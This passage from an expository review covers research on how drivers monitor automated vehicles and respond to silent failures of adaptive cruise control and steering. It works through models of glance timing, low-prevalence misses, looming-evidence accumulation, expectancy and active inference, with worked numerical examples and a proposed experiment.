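On this view, people look again when the chance of a failure since their last look reaches a threshold. This threshold, which Senders and colleagues describe, depends on what people lose by looking and what they would lose by missing something.

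Suppose the driver has 4 seconds to notice, and a glance takes one second, worth about half a penny at £20 an hour.

| Silent failures | Average harm at which a look every 4 seconds pays |
|---|---|
| 1 per 100 hours | £500 |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | £5,000 |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | £500,000 |
| 1 per 1,000,000 hours | £5 million |

If one missed failure in ten leads to a crash that costs £100,000 in damage and injuries, the average harm per missed failure is £10,000. On these figures, the driver should look every four seconds if there is one failure per 1,000 hours, but never if there is one per 100,000 hours. A driver who never looked would miss the failure when it came, but the decision not to look would still have been right, at least if half a penny is a fair price for a glance.

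So Moray and Inagaki's reply works for extremely reliable systems or small harms. It works much less well for a car at motorway speed, where a glance takes little effort and a crash can kill people, including people who never agreed to the risk. The calculation leaves out how tiring it is to look up every four seconds for hours, but the burden of each glance would have to be much greater before ignoring the road became sensible.

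The bigger problem is that drivers don't know the failure rate, λ. A system that fails once per 1,000 hours has an 82% chance of running for 200 hours without a failure, so a driver who has seen no failures in that time can't easily tell it from one that fails once per million hours. With the same £10,000 of harm, the first system calls for a look every four seconds and the second for none. The driver might reasonably conclude that their system hardly ever fails, and given that belief, they may be right to stop checking.

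### Missing rare things while looking

Research on visual search suggests that a look is not always enough to catch a failure, although everything so far has assumed it is. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a task modelled on screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They missed more tools because the tools were rarer, as they were no harder to see. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect.

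Part of the explanation is that people stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything. They also raise their criterion, the amount of evidence they need before they report a target. Under signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such decisions, an observer who wants to make as few errors as possible overall should demand more evidence when targets are rare, because nearly all suspicious shapes are then harmless. If this observer misses 7% of targets when half the images contain one, the theory predicts a miss rate of about 22% when one image in ten contains a target and about 51% when one in a hundred does. Real people shifted in the same direction, but not as far.

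The observer in the calculation tries to minimise the number of errors, so it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. That is a strange goal for detecting bombs or braking cars, where a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

Researchers later disagreed about how persistent the effect is. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last answer, and the effect largely disappeared. This suggests that many misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing "no". In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues found the effect more persistent with simulated X-rays of luggage. Making people slow down didn't eliminate it. False alarms fell as misses rose, as a shift in criterion should produce. Brief practice with frequent targets and feedback did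 help.

The effect also appears outside laboratory studies of students. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes an experiment that slipped test cases into the normal workload of radiologists who screen for breast cancer, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a set where half had cancer, they missed 12%. *Taking Prevalence Effects on the Road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2023) used clips from dashboard cameras and found that people also miss more road hazards when hazards are rare.

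A silent failure is far rarer than one image in a hundred, so the low-prevalence effect ought to apply to drivers with reliable automation, and it could contribute to crashes in which the driver was looking at the hazard. It also slightly weakens the case for checking. If the driver misses 30% of failures even when looking, the break-even harm at one failure per 1,000 hours rises from £5,000 to about £7,100. But the image of a braking car keeps growing, whereas a luggage image stays the same until the screener answers, so a stricter criterion would probably make most drivers respond late rather than miss the car altogether.

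A driving experiment gives a hint of how late, although it wasn't about automation. In *Prepared for the expected but unready for the unexpected*, Massironi, Petilli and colleagues (2025) had 24 young adults drive in a simulator at up to 80 km/h and brake when a red-and-white octagon appeared. In one block of trials, only this target appeared. In the two other blocks, distractors appeared in two-thirds of the trials. One block used a plain pink octagon as the distractor, and the other used the target turned upside down, which is much easier to confuse with the target.

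The comparison used only trials in which the target appeared alone, so the drivers were responding to the same display in every block. They took 1.02 seconds to respond when they had no reason to expect distractors, 1.07 seconds when they expected pink octagons and 1.13 seconds when they expected upside-down targets. The target appeared in half the trials of every block, so its frequency can't explain the difference. Massironi and colleagues think the drivers became more cautious about responding when they expected lookalikes. Drivers also steered somewhat more steadily when they expected distractors on stretches where the curvature varied more.

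For drivers with adaptive cruise control, every normal braking event resembles a failure. If they too become more cautious, they should brake later in a silent failure. But the delays in this experiment were only 0.05 and 0.11 seconds, or 1.1 and 2.4 metres at 80 km/h, which is too small to explain much of a delay measured in seconds. The octagons also appeared at full size over the scene and posed no danger, and the researchers timed when drivers lifted their foot from the accelerator, which happens before they press the brake. With a slowly growing image, the same increase in caution might delay drivers more, because the extra evidence takes longer to arrive.

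### Appropriate uncertainty

Kujala and Lappi have a similar complaint to Moray and Inagaki's. Saying after a crash that the driver wasn't paying enough attention explains nothing unless we can say how much attention was enough without knowing about the crash. Nobody can be fully attentive all the time, and most lapses on the road do no harm. They propose defining attentiveness as appropriate uncertainty, which means that the driver's uncertainty grows at a rate that fits the situation and the driver looks before it gets too large.

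Kujala and Lappi's account builds directly on Senders. In the experiments they draw on, a visor or blank screen blocks the driver's view, and the driver presses a button to see the road for a moment. The time that drivers choose to go without seeing shows how quickly they become uncertain. Kujala and Lappi suggest that while the view is blocked, the brain generates many guesses about where the car might be. The driver could sensibly look when these guesses become too spread out, or as soon as any one of them has the car crossing the edge of the road, however unlikely that guess is. With the second rule, the driver doesn't need to estimate tiny probabilities, which brains probably do badly.

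Oddly, this view implies that attentive drivers become uncertain faster. They generate more guesses, so their most extreme guess reaches the edge of the road sooner and they look back at the road sooner.

The older view and predictive processing largely agree that people look most where they expect to learn most. Engström and colleagues point out that SEEV's expectancy is close to expected surprise, so monitoring as an epistemic action is in many ways the same idea in different terms. Predictive processing adds an account of where expectancy comes from and how each look changes it, whereas in SEEV somebody has to supply the expectancy rating. Predictive processing can also help explain why a driver who is already looking at the road still doesn't respond, which a model of glances alone can't.

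SEEV has the advantage of predicting shares of glances, which researchers can compare with eye-tracking data. Its terms for salience and effort cover features a designer can change, such as how close a display is to the driver's line of sight. Its separate term for value also lets it describe a driver who expects nothing to happen but looks anyway because a crash would be terrible.

Kujala and Lappi's second rule does not depend on how unlikely the worst guess is, so it should protect such a driver too, but only if the driver generates that guess. If the cruise control brakes on time in every future the driver imagines, none of them ends in a collision, and the driver sees no need to look up. A driver who has seen the system fail even once can imagine a worse outcome and should look up sooner.

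## The view that responses follow accumulated visual evidence

A driver who looks up still has to see that something is wrong, and early in a silent failure there isn't much to see. According to the accumulation view, drivers brake late because the visual evidence builds up slowly.

### Fixed reaction times

Traffic researchers used to treat response time mainly as a property of the driver, meaning the time the brain takes to process a signal and move the foot to the brake. *A farewell to brake reaction times?* describes influential figures from a 2000 review by Green. Green put typical braking times at about 0.7 seconds for an event the driver fully expects, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common one, such as brake lights coming on ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise, such as something suddenly entering the driver's path.

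In Green's scheme, response time depends much more on expectancy than on the situation. A surprised driver should take about 1.5 seconds to brake whether the obstacle is 20 metres away or 100. Summala objected the same year that drivers can brake within a second of a highly unexpected event if it is urgent enough, which is faster than Green's figure for ordinary brake lights.

Experiments on following a car that brakes also fit badly with fixed values, since their average response times run from about 0.55 to 3.5 seconds. Engström, Markkula and colleagues (2018), in *Simulating the effect of cognitive load on braking responses*, describe a meta-analysis that traced most of this spread to one feature of the experiments. It covered six studies and ten experimental conditions. About 88% of the variance in average response time followed from the time gap between the two cars when the one ahead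 started to brake. For drivers with no other task, the best-fitting line was

response time = 0.29 + 0.445 × time gap

with both times in seconds. The line gives 0.73 seconds for a gap of 1 second and 1.4 seconds for a gap of 2.5 seconds. The 88% makes the fit look better than it would for individual drivers, because averaging removes most of the differences between people. Some of the studies also described their set-up so incompletely that the gap had to be estimated.

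The same studies tested drivers who had a second task that needed thought but not vision, such as a phone conversation. The task added only about 0.04 seconds to response times at a gap of 1 second, but about 0.7 seconds at a gap of 2.5 seconds. Engström and colleagues attribute this difference to the cues drivers used. In many of these experiments, drivers knew that the car ahead would brake, so they could watch for its brake lights. This takes deliberate effort, because brake lights in ordinary traffic often require no response. Drivers who are busy with a conversation have to rely on looming instead, which takes longer to appear when the gap is long. A driver who has let adaptive cruise control deal with brake lights for months may also have to rely on looming, even without a second task.

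### Braking in real crashes

The crash and near-crash recordings in *A farewell to brake reaction times?* can be used to test this view on drivers who weren't expecting anything. The recordings came from volunteers' cars in the United States and from commercial fleets in the United States and Africa. Researchers measured the width of the vehicle ahead in the video, frame by frame, to work out how much looming each driver had seen.

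Responses clustered around looming (1/τ) of 0.2 per second, which corresponds to a time to collision of about 5 seconds. In 142 events, the driver looked back at the road after looming had passed this level. Drivers braked within a second in 141 of these events, and after 0.42 seconds on average. They were surely surprised, yet their average response took less than a third of the time that Green allowed for a surprise.

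In another 122 events, the driver was already watching the road when the looming passed 0.2 per second. Drivers braked before that point in 20 of these events, within the next second in 80, and later in 22. So watching the road did not lead to a quick response while the looming was weak.

Brake lights explain little of this. In 59% of the events they were on throughout the driver's last look at the road, and in 7% they never came on. When they came on during that look, the driver usually braked more than a second later, and sometimes five or six seconds later.

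A driver with a long response time may therefore have responded quickly to the looming. When the simulated van brakes at 3.5 m/s², its looming takes about three seconds to reach 0.2 per second, so a driver with a response time of 3.5 seconds braked only about half a second after that.

The exact level is less certain than this example suggests. The recordings fit a threshold of 0.02 radians per second in the image's rate of growth (dθ/dt) about as well. For a vehicle 1.8 metres wide, the two thresholds coincide at 18 metres but differ at longer distances. The van's image would reach 0.02 radians per second only about 4.3 seconds after the van started to brake. A model fitted to short gaps could therefore be wrong by more than a second at a long one.

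Selection probably also distorts the numbers somewhat, because drivers who braked early avoided any near-crash and so never entered the data. The remaining drivers might therefore look as though they were waiting for strong looming. But selection alone would not explain why responses fall off so sharply soon after 0.2 per second. The pattern also appears in experiments that recorded every driver. A model fitted to the crash recordings accounted for 73% of the variance in average response time across four simulator studies, whose averages ranged from about 1 to 3 seconds, although four averages is a small sample.

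Models based on looming also predict drivers' responses well when automation is driving. McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures*, tested drivers in a simulated platoon, a line of automated vehicles following one another. They found that these models captured the drivers' responses better than a traditional reaction-time model.

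### How evidence accumulates

A threshold on looming describes roughly when people brake, but it doesn't explain why the threshold has that value or why drivers vary so much around it. Evidence accumulation, a standard model of decisions in psychology and neuroscience, offers an explanation for both. The driver does not respond to the signal at any one moment. A running total of evidence, E, builds up in small time steps Δt:

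E(t + Δt) = E(t) + [g·s(t) − k·E(t)]·Δt + σ·√Δt·z

The input s is the signal at that moment, such as the growth rate of the image. The gain g sets how strongly the input counts. The leak k removes a share of the existing total at each step, so old evidence fades. The last term is noise, where z is a new random number drawn at each step from a bell curve centred on zero, and σ sets its size. When E reaches a threshold, which we can set to 1, the driver starts to respond, and the foot reaches the brake a little later. The model does not require the driver to be aware of the total.

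An invented example shows why people respond later to a gentle failure than to an abrupt one. It has no leak or noise, a gain of 2, and a driver who responds when the accumulated total reaches 1. The signal grows by 1 unit per second in the abrupt failure and by a quarter of a unit per second in the gentle one. If the signal grows at rate a, the total after t seconds is at², so the driver responds at t = 1/√a, which is 1 second for the abrupt failure and 2 seconds for the gentle one. The table compares these times with those of a driver who has a fixed reaction time and a driver who responds when the signal itself reaches 1.

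| | Response to abrupt failure | Response to gentle failure | Signal at response to gentle failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reaction time | 1 second | 1 second | 0.25 |
| Fixed threshold on the signal | 1 second | 4 seconds | 1 |
| Accumulation | 1 second | 2 seconds | 0.5 |

The accumulation view predicts a result between those of the other two views. The driver takes longer to respond to a gentle failure than to a severe one, but the signal is weaker at the moment of response, because a weak signal can add up to the same total as a strong one if it lasts longer.

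Responses to gentle failures come later than responses to abrupt ones, and noise also makes them more variable. In the example, the total is rising at 2 units per second when it reaches the threshold in the abrupt failure, and at 1 unit per second in the gentle one. A random error of 0.1 in the total therefore shifts the response by 0.05 seconds in the abrupt failure and by 0.1 seconds in the gentle one. Noise also has longer to build up in the gentle failure. This fits the crash recordings, where drivers who looked back at the road when looming was already strong braked at nearly the same moment, while the braking times of drivers who watched it grow were spread over several seconds.

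Leak matters most when the signal is very weak. With a gain of 2 and a leak of 0.5 per second, a steady signal s can raise the total only to 4s, so a signal below 0.25 would never reach a threshold of 1 without noise, however long it lasted. In principle, a car could drift out of its lane so slowly that a driver watching it would not respond, because the evidence would fade as fast as it arrived.

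Markkula, Uludağ and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulation of continuously time-varying sensory evidence constrains neural and behavioral responses*, tested whether people detect an approaching car by accumulating visual evidence over time or by responding once its image grows at a fixed threshold rate. People looked at a picture of the back of a car on a screen. It appeared at the size of a real car 20 or 40 metres away, and after a random delay it grew as if the car were braking at 0.35 or 0.7 m/s². They pressed a key as soon as they saw it coming closer. The 22 people in the analysis responded at lower rates of growth when the image grew more slowly, as accumulation predicts. With a fixed threshold, they should have responded at the same rate of growth every time.

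A threshold model can partly explain this if it includes noise, because noise has more time to push a slowly growing signal over the threshold. So Markkula and colleagues compared how well each model reproduced the full spread of each person's response times. The accumulation model fit better for all but one person. Adding leak did not improve it, although the researchers think leak may matter for slower looming, since without it noise alone could eventually push the accumulated evidence over the threshold.

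Recordings of brain activity from the same experiment fit this view less neatly. In earlier studies, a signal over the back of the head had seemed to follow evidence as it built up. Here it started less than half a second before the key press in all conditions, even though average response times ranged from 1.1 to 2.4 seconds. Markkula and colleagues suggest that one process accumulates looming and passes on only its result, and that the brain signal reflects a later process that turns the result into an action. They also suggest that people may have almost no awareness of the earlier process. If so, a driver could watch a gap close for a second or two without feeling that anything was wrong. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the recordings, so it needs a separate test.

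### Steering failures on a bend

Mole and colleagues looked for the same pattern in silent failures of automated steering. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds took part, and the analysis excluded one who kept moving the wheel during automation. Participants sat in a fixed simulator with their hands resting loosely on the wheel while the car drove itself at 8 m/s (about 18 mph) along a road 3 metres wide. After two seconds on a straight, the car entered a bend with a radius of 80 metres. Between 5 and 9 seconds into each 15-second trial, it began to turn slightly too much or too little and drifted towards the edge. Drivers had to keep the car on the road, and could take control by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

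The failure had 28 versions. The most abrupt would have taken the car off the road in 2.2 seconds, and the gentlest in nearly 20, well after the trial ended. Each person did 192 trials. In half of them, they also did an auditory memory task, in which they listened to a stream of letters, pressed a button whenever they heard one of two target letters, and reported at the end how many of each they had heard.

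The researchers measured the margin at takeover, meaning the time to lane crossing that remained when the driver pulled the paddle. Without the memory task, the average was

margin at takeover ≈ 0.33 + 0.36 × initial time to lane crossing

with all times in seconds. Take the failure that would put the car off the road in 4.7 seconds. The margin is 0.33 + 0.36 × 4.7, or about 2.0 seconds, so the driver took over after about 2.7 seconds. The table gives the results of the same sum for two other failures.

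| Initial time to lane crossing | Response time | Margin at takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 seconds | 1.1 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 4.7 seconds | 2.7 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
| 7.1 seconds | 4.2 seconds | 2.9 seconds |

For each extra second available after a failure, drivers responded about 0.64 seconds later and kept the other 0.36 seconds as margin. They would have kept the whole second if their reaction time were fixed, and none of it if they always waited for the same margin. Mole and colleagues point out that accumulation could produce this pattern. A noisy threshold could too, so the case for accumulation rests more on the looming experiment, which compared the two explanations directly. The linear relationship also can't hold for extremely abrupt failures, because below about half a second it gives a margin longer than the time available.

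The memory task cut the margin by about 0.1 seconds and made responses roughly 10% more variable. Drivers also steered about 12% less sharply for a given margin. The small delay is a little surprising because Engström and colleagues knew of no study with realistic signals in which mental load had slowed braking in response to unexpected looming. They argue that load does not affect well-practised responses. Mole and colleagues suggest that taking over from failed automation was new to nearly everyone, so it needed the deliberate control that the memory task was using up. Failures are supposed to be rare, so drivers on real roads may never get enough practice to take over without that control.

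Responses varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 30% of the average margin, or roughly 0.6 seconds for the 4.7-second failure. Variation within the same driver from trial to trial accounted for about 61% of the total, differences between drivers for about 35%, and uncertainty in the estimates for the rest. These shares are approximate because there were only 19 people, but they suggest that picking out quick drivers or warning slow ones would address less than half of the variation. A driver who catches one failure in good time may respond much later to an identical one.

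Drivers in the experiment left the road in only 0.25% of trials. The main reason to distrust this figure as a guide to real driving is that a steering bias occurred in every trial, so drivers only had to work out when the automation would fail and how badly. In 2.5% of trials they took over before anything had gone wrong, which suggests that some were ready to act on very little evidence. They also had no traffic to deal with and little else to look at, but they couldn't hear an engine or feel the car move, and either cue might have helped them.

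Mole and colleagues used their model to estimate the effect of a delay in taking over. They counted a takeover as too late if it left a margin of less than half a second. By that measure, drivers would take over too late in 1.3% of failures that allow 2 seconds, or 4.4% with the memory task. The researchers then added one second, an estimate of how much slower people are when they have not met a takeover before. They applied this to two typical British bends, where a car that stopped turning would leave its lane in 1.6 or 2.7 seconds. With the added delay, the car would leave its lane in more than three-quarters of the failures. The extra second comes from studies of alerted handovers, so it may be wrong for silent failures, but even half of it would matter when the whole failure lasts two seconds.

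### How expectancy enters

Accumulation explains why a weak signal leads to a late response, whatever the driver expects. An accumulation model can also include expectancy, most simply by adjusting where accumulation starts. A driver who thinks a failure is unlikely starts further from the threshold and needs more evidence to reach it.

Here is an invented example. Suppose a driver takes a series of independent samples of the scene, and each one is three times as likely if the automation has failed as if it is working. By Bayes' rule, each sample multiplies the odds of a failure by 3:

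odds after n samples = prior odds × 3ⁿ

If each sample triples the odds, a driver who starts with odds of 1 to 100 passes even odds after five samples (3⁴ is 81 and 3⁵ is 243), and one who starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 passes them after nine (3⁸ is 6,561 and 3⁹ is 19,683). Taking the logarithm of the odds turns each multiplication into an addition, so this is an accumulator in which drivers add the same amount per sample but start from different values.

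If each sample took 0.3 seconds, the four extra samples would take 1.2 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 33 metres. Both drivers see the same road and interpret each sample correctly. The more trusting driver responds later only because they started with a lower expectation of failure, and that expectation is accurate if failures really are that rare.

A sensible driver wouldn't wait for even odds before braking, since a crash is much worse than braking for nothing. Suppose both drivers brake once the odds of a failure pass 1 to 10. One then needs three samples and the other needs seven. The lower threshold makes both drivers brake sooner, but the gap between them is still four samples.

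In this example, the number of samples the driver needs grows slowly as trust in the automation increases. At starting odds of 1 to 1,000,000 the driver needs 13 samples, only four more than at 1 to 10,000. Improving the automation this much makes each failure somewhat harder to catch but removes 99% of failures, so it is usually worthwhile.

The difference shrinks if the evidence gets stronger over time, as looming does. If successive samples multiply the odds by 3, 9, 27 and 81, the driver who starts at 1 to 100 needs three samples and the driver who starts at 1 to 10,000 needs four. Expectancy should therefore affect response time less in abrupt failures than in gentle ones, which would explain how the surprised drivers in the crash recordings could brake 0.42 seconds after looking up.

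Nobody knows how large the effect is outside invented examples. *A farewell to brake reaction times?* offers a rough comparison. People who are waiting for looming in controlled tests typically detect it at about 0.003 radians per second, while the drivers in the recordings mostly braked at around 0.02. The simulated van's image would reach the lower value after about 1.9 seconds and the higher one after 4.3. But expectancy can't account for all of the 2.4-second difference, because people in tests only have to report that they see something, while drivers have to decide that it calls for braking.

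Some of the most delayed responses in the recordings fit the idea more closely. In several, the vehicle ahead had signalled that it was leaving the motorway and then stopped in the lane, much as the exiting truck did. In an accumulator model, the turn signal can count as evidence against braking, which the looming then has to outweigh. The researchers describe this as anecdotal.

Expectancy could also act on the gain, so that a driver who expects no trouble gives looming less weight, or on the input itself. The steering model in *Sustained sensorimotor control as intermittent decisions about prediction errors* (Markkula, Boer and colleagues, 2018) takes the latter approach by accumulating prediction error. The accumulation view is therefore compatible with predictive processing, and researchers have combined the two in models of silent cruise control failures.

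Average response times can't distinguish a lower starting point from a lower gain. Without leak or noise, halving the gain delays the response by as much as doubling the distance to the threshold, for any signal. If noise of the same size is present in both cases, halving the gain makes response times about twice as variable as doubling the distance does. A driver who thinks a failure unlikely but gives looming its full weight should therefore be late by a fairly consistent amount, while the delay should vary more for a driver who gives looming little weight.

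## Whether drivers ignore expected signals or respond more slowly

When adaptive cruise control fails without warning, drivers brake later than they do without it. They may be discounting the looming (the growth of the lead car's image as they approach it) that they expect the system to handle, and responding only to any looming beyond that. Or they may be giving all looming less weight, because watching a machine drive lowers their arousal (general alertness) and evidence that they need to brake builds up more slowly.

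The two explanations suggest different remedies. If drivers discount expected looming, a system that brakes earlier in ordinary traffic would lead them to expect less of it, so they should detect its failures sooner. If they respond slowly because of low arousal, earlier braking would not help, but shorter drives might.

### Two models of the same delay

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues turned both explanations into accumulation models and compared them on the 49 drivers in their simulator study. The two models share one equation:

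dA/dt = k·ε(t) − m + noise

As before, k is the gain, ε is the looming prediction error, and the driver brakes when the total A reaches 1. m stands for all the evidence for or against braking other than looming.

The expected-looming model keeps the gain that drivers had with ordinary cruise control, but subtracts the looming that a working adaptive cruise control would have allowed. The lower-gain model subtracts no looming and instead reduces the gain, k. The reason for reducing it is that people with too little to do become tired and under-aroused, and earlier studies had found that a lower gain accounts well for their slower responses.

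Some algebra shows what the driver is waiting for in each model. Looming (1/τ) is the closing speed divided by the gap, so adding it up over time gives the logarithm of how much the gap has shrunk. Without noise or m, a driver who expects no looming brakes when

ln(starting gap / present gap) = 1/k

The fitted gain (k) for ordinary cruise control was 4.8, which means the driver brakes when the gap has shrunk to 81% of its starting size. In the lower-gain model, the fitted k for the adaptive system is 1.6, so the driver waits until the gap is down to 54%. In the expected-looming model, k stays at 4.8, and the driver brakes when the gap is 81% of the size it would have been at that moment if the system had worked.

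The table applies these rules to the simulated van. It assumes that a working system would start braking two seconds after the van and brake just as hard.

| Van's braking | Ordinary cruise control | Silent failure, expected looming | Silent failure, lower gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m/s² | 2.95 s | 4.47 s | 4.64 s |
| 3.5 m/s² | 2.73 s | 4.24 s | 4.29 s |
| 4.0 m/s² | 2.56 s | 4.06 s | 4.02 s |

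In one model, expected looming adds about 1.5 seconds to the response however hard the van brakes. In the other, a lower gain makes every response 57% longer, which adds 1.69 seconds in the gentlest failure and 1.46 seconds in the hardest. The two models never differ by more than 0.2 seconds in these failures.

### What the simulator data can decide

Mole and colleagues note that both mechanisms reproduced the main trends, in which drivers braked later with the adaptive system and later still when the van braked gently. That was almost guaranteed, because Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues had chosen the lower gain for their predictions before the experiment so that it gave roughly the same times as the other model. An older model by Seppelt and Lee, in which drivers brake 1.5 seconds after the time to collision falls to 4 seconds, also predicted very similar times. When three different mechanisms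 predict nearly the same averages, matching those averages is weak evidence for any of them.

The researchers therefore tested whether the delay caused by automation shrank as the van braked harder. They found no significant effect (p = 0.17) and took this as tentative support for the expected-looming model. I would give this result very little weight, and they note that the data trended in the direction the lower-gain model predicts. The effect they were trying to detect is only about 0.2 seconds in the table. If the delay varies between drivers with a standard deviation of 0.7 seconds, a study would need about 150 drivers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that effect, and this one had about 16.

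The lower-gain model did better overall when the researchers compared the two using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how well a model fits the data and adds a penalty for each free parameter. Lower scores are better, and the lower-gain model scored 260.4 while the expected-looming model scored 266.4. By the usual conversion, that difference is about 20 to 1 in favour of the lower-gain model.

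Most of this advantage seems to come from the spread of the responses. Drivers' braking times varied more with the adaptive system than either model predicted, and the expected-looming model was further off. But that model assumed every driver knew exactly how the system would have braked. If drivers' expectations of when the system would start braking had a standard deviation of half a second, this alone would give their response times a standard deviation of about 0.36 seconds in the scenario above. The extra spread could therefore come from differences in what drivers expected.

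The expected-looming model has the advantage of predicting the average delay in silent failures using only parameters fitted to the drives with ordinary cruise control. The lower-gain model could account for those delays only with a new gain fitted to them.

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues did not measure arousal, but they doubt that the drive before the first failure was long enough to lower it. However, all the drivers had already spent about 25 minutes driving with ordinary cruise control. If they were tired by then, the measured effect of automation would include the effect of their tiredness.

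Neither model predicted the absolute response times correctly in advance. The researchers first set the gain at 2.7, using five earlier simulator studies in which the braking was a real surprise. This gain explained 77% of the variance in those studies' average response times, but the resulting predictions for the new experiment were 0.7 to 0.9 seconds too long. The researchers suggest that drivers responded faster than predicted because they had experienced the same kind of event several times.

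On this evidence, expectation is the better explanation of the average delay, mainly because it fit the delay without adjustment. Low arousal may still contribute, especially after an hour or two of monotonous motorway driving, which this study did not test.

Both models also leave out the deceleration that the driver feels. According to earlier studies that Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues cite, drivers use the deceleration of adaptive cruise control as a cue to look at the road. That cue is absent in a silent failure. A driver who looked up late for this reason would brake late even with sufficient arousal and without discounting any looming.

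### An experiment that would separate them

A better test would change what drivers expect while keeping the failure the same. One group could practice with a system that starts braking one second after the vehicle ahead, and another with a system that waits two seconds. Both groups would drive for the same time and encounter the same number of normal braking events. Each system would then fail silently while the van ahead braked at 3.5 m/s².

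With the fitted gain of 4.8, the expected-looming model predicts that the first group will brake after 3.5 seconds and the second after 4.2 seconds. The lower-gain model predicts no difference if the groups are equally alert. If the standard deviation is again 0.7 seconds, about 15 drivers per group would be enough to detect the predicted difference, a tenth of the number needed for the earlier test.

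The experiment could vary arousal separately. Half of each group would experience the failure after ten minutes and half after an hour on an empty, monotonous road. If arousal matters, the drivers who wait an hour should take longer to brake, whichever system they have learned. The researchers would have to measure arousal just before the failure, for example with heart rate and sleepiness ratings, because some people stay alert for an hour and others are drowsy from the start.

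Each driver should meet only one failure, because drivers in the simulator study responded faster to the second one. The van should also brake in different places so that drivers can't learn where to be ready.

The main weakness of this design is that late braking by the system may make drivers nervous. They might then watch the road more closely and respond sooner, which would hide the effect of expected looming. Eye tracking would show whether they had watched the road more closely.

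Arousal may also be hard to separate from expectation. *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) calculates arousal from a simulated driver's uncertainty about whether a collision is coming. Arousal is highest when the driver thinks a collision is as likely as not, and close to zero when the driver is sure there won't be one. If real arousal works this way, a driver who is certain that the system will brake has low arousal because of that expectation. But low arousal in this model means low alertness to danger, not tiredness from monotony, and the study simulated arousal without measuring it in drivers.

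### When the clock should start

Researchers at Waymo, a driverless taxi company, developed a framework in which drivers' expectations determine when they begin to respond. A driver starts with a prior belief about what will happen, such as "the van will keep its speed". Response time is measured from the first observation that doesn't fit this belief. Surprising evidence then accumulates until the belief has changed enough to trigger braking or steering.

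When a car ahead brakes for a red light, the driver behind expects it, so it makes little sense to measure reaction time from when the brake lights come on. On an otherwise empty motorway the same lights are surprising, and reaction time should be measured from them.

Under the framework, whether a driver responds slowly to a silent failure depends on when the first surprising moment occurs. In the table, when the van brakes at 3.5 m/s², the expected-looming driver brakes 4.24 seconds after the van does. Nothing surprising happens for the first two seconds, because a working system would not yet have braked either. Counted from the first surprising moment, the response takes 2.24 seconds, less than the 2.73 seconds the same driver takes with ordinary cruise control. The driver accumulates evidence at the normal rate and brakes late only because the surprise comes late, whereas the driver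 in the lower-gain model accumulates evidence more slowly.

The Waymo researchers tried a simple version on recordings of 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was watching the road. People marked the first surprising moment in each video, following written rules, and then the moment when the looming became unmistakable. They called the time between the two the ramp-up time. The best-fitting line was

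response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time

in seconds. The correlation was 0.55, so much of the variation remained unexplained.

To measure how far the belief itself moves, researchers can use Bayesian surprise, which Dinparastdjadid and colleagues, also at Waymo, describe as the divergence between the prior and the belief after the observation (the posterior):

Bayesian surprise = Σ posterior × log₂(posterior / prior)

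The sum runs over all the possibilities the driver is considering. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 1% chance that the cruise control has failed, and one second of unexpected looming raises that probability to 50%. The Bayesian surprise is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.3 bits.

### From surprise to a new plan

So far, the models cover when a driver responds but not how. Active inference is a mathematical form of predictive processing that covers both, because people in it also act to reduce the surprise they expect in the future. A driver considers several plans and chooses the one with the lowest expected free energy:

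expected free energy = −(pragmatic value) − (epistemic value)

*Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2023) explains the two parts, pragmatic value and epistemic value. Pragmatic value measures how well a plan's likely outcomes match the driver's preferences. The theory expresses preferences as probabilities, so an outcome the driver strongly wants to avoid gets a very low probability. Pragmatic value is the average logarithm of these probabilities. Epistemic value is the plan's expected Bayesian surprise, or how much the driver can expect to learn from it. Epistemic actions such as mirror checks score highly on this measure.

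In an invented example, a driver's preferences give a probability of about 0.8 to carrying on undisturbed, 0.2 to slowing down and 0.0001 to a crash. The natural logarithms of these are about −0.2, −1.6 and −9.2. Braking, if it is sure to prevent the crash, has a pragmatic value of −1.6. Carrying on has a value of −0.2 if there is no crash and −9.2 if there is. If the driver would learn nothing from either plan, braking is better once they put the chance of crashing by carrying on above about 15%. A driver who is relying on the cruise control takes longer to reach that estimate, because in most of the futures they imagine, the car brakes by itself.

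*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) combines this kind of planning with accumulation. The simulated driver keeps to one plan and, at each moment, adds up how far the plan's predicted outcomes fall short of the most preferred ones. When the total reaches a threshold, the driver looks for a new plan with lower expected free energy. The researchers call the shortfall surprise, but they calculate it from probabilities that describe what the driver wants rather than what the driver expects, so even a crash the driver has predicted can count as surprising.

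In one run, both cars were travelling at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart, when the one ahead braked hard. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, because weak looming falls below a perceptual threshold. It then took another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to change plan and 0.2 seconds to move its foot to the brake, for a total of 1.4 seconds.

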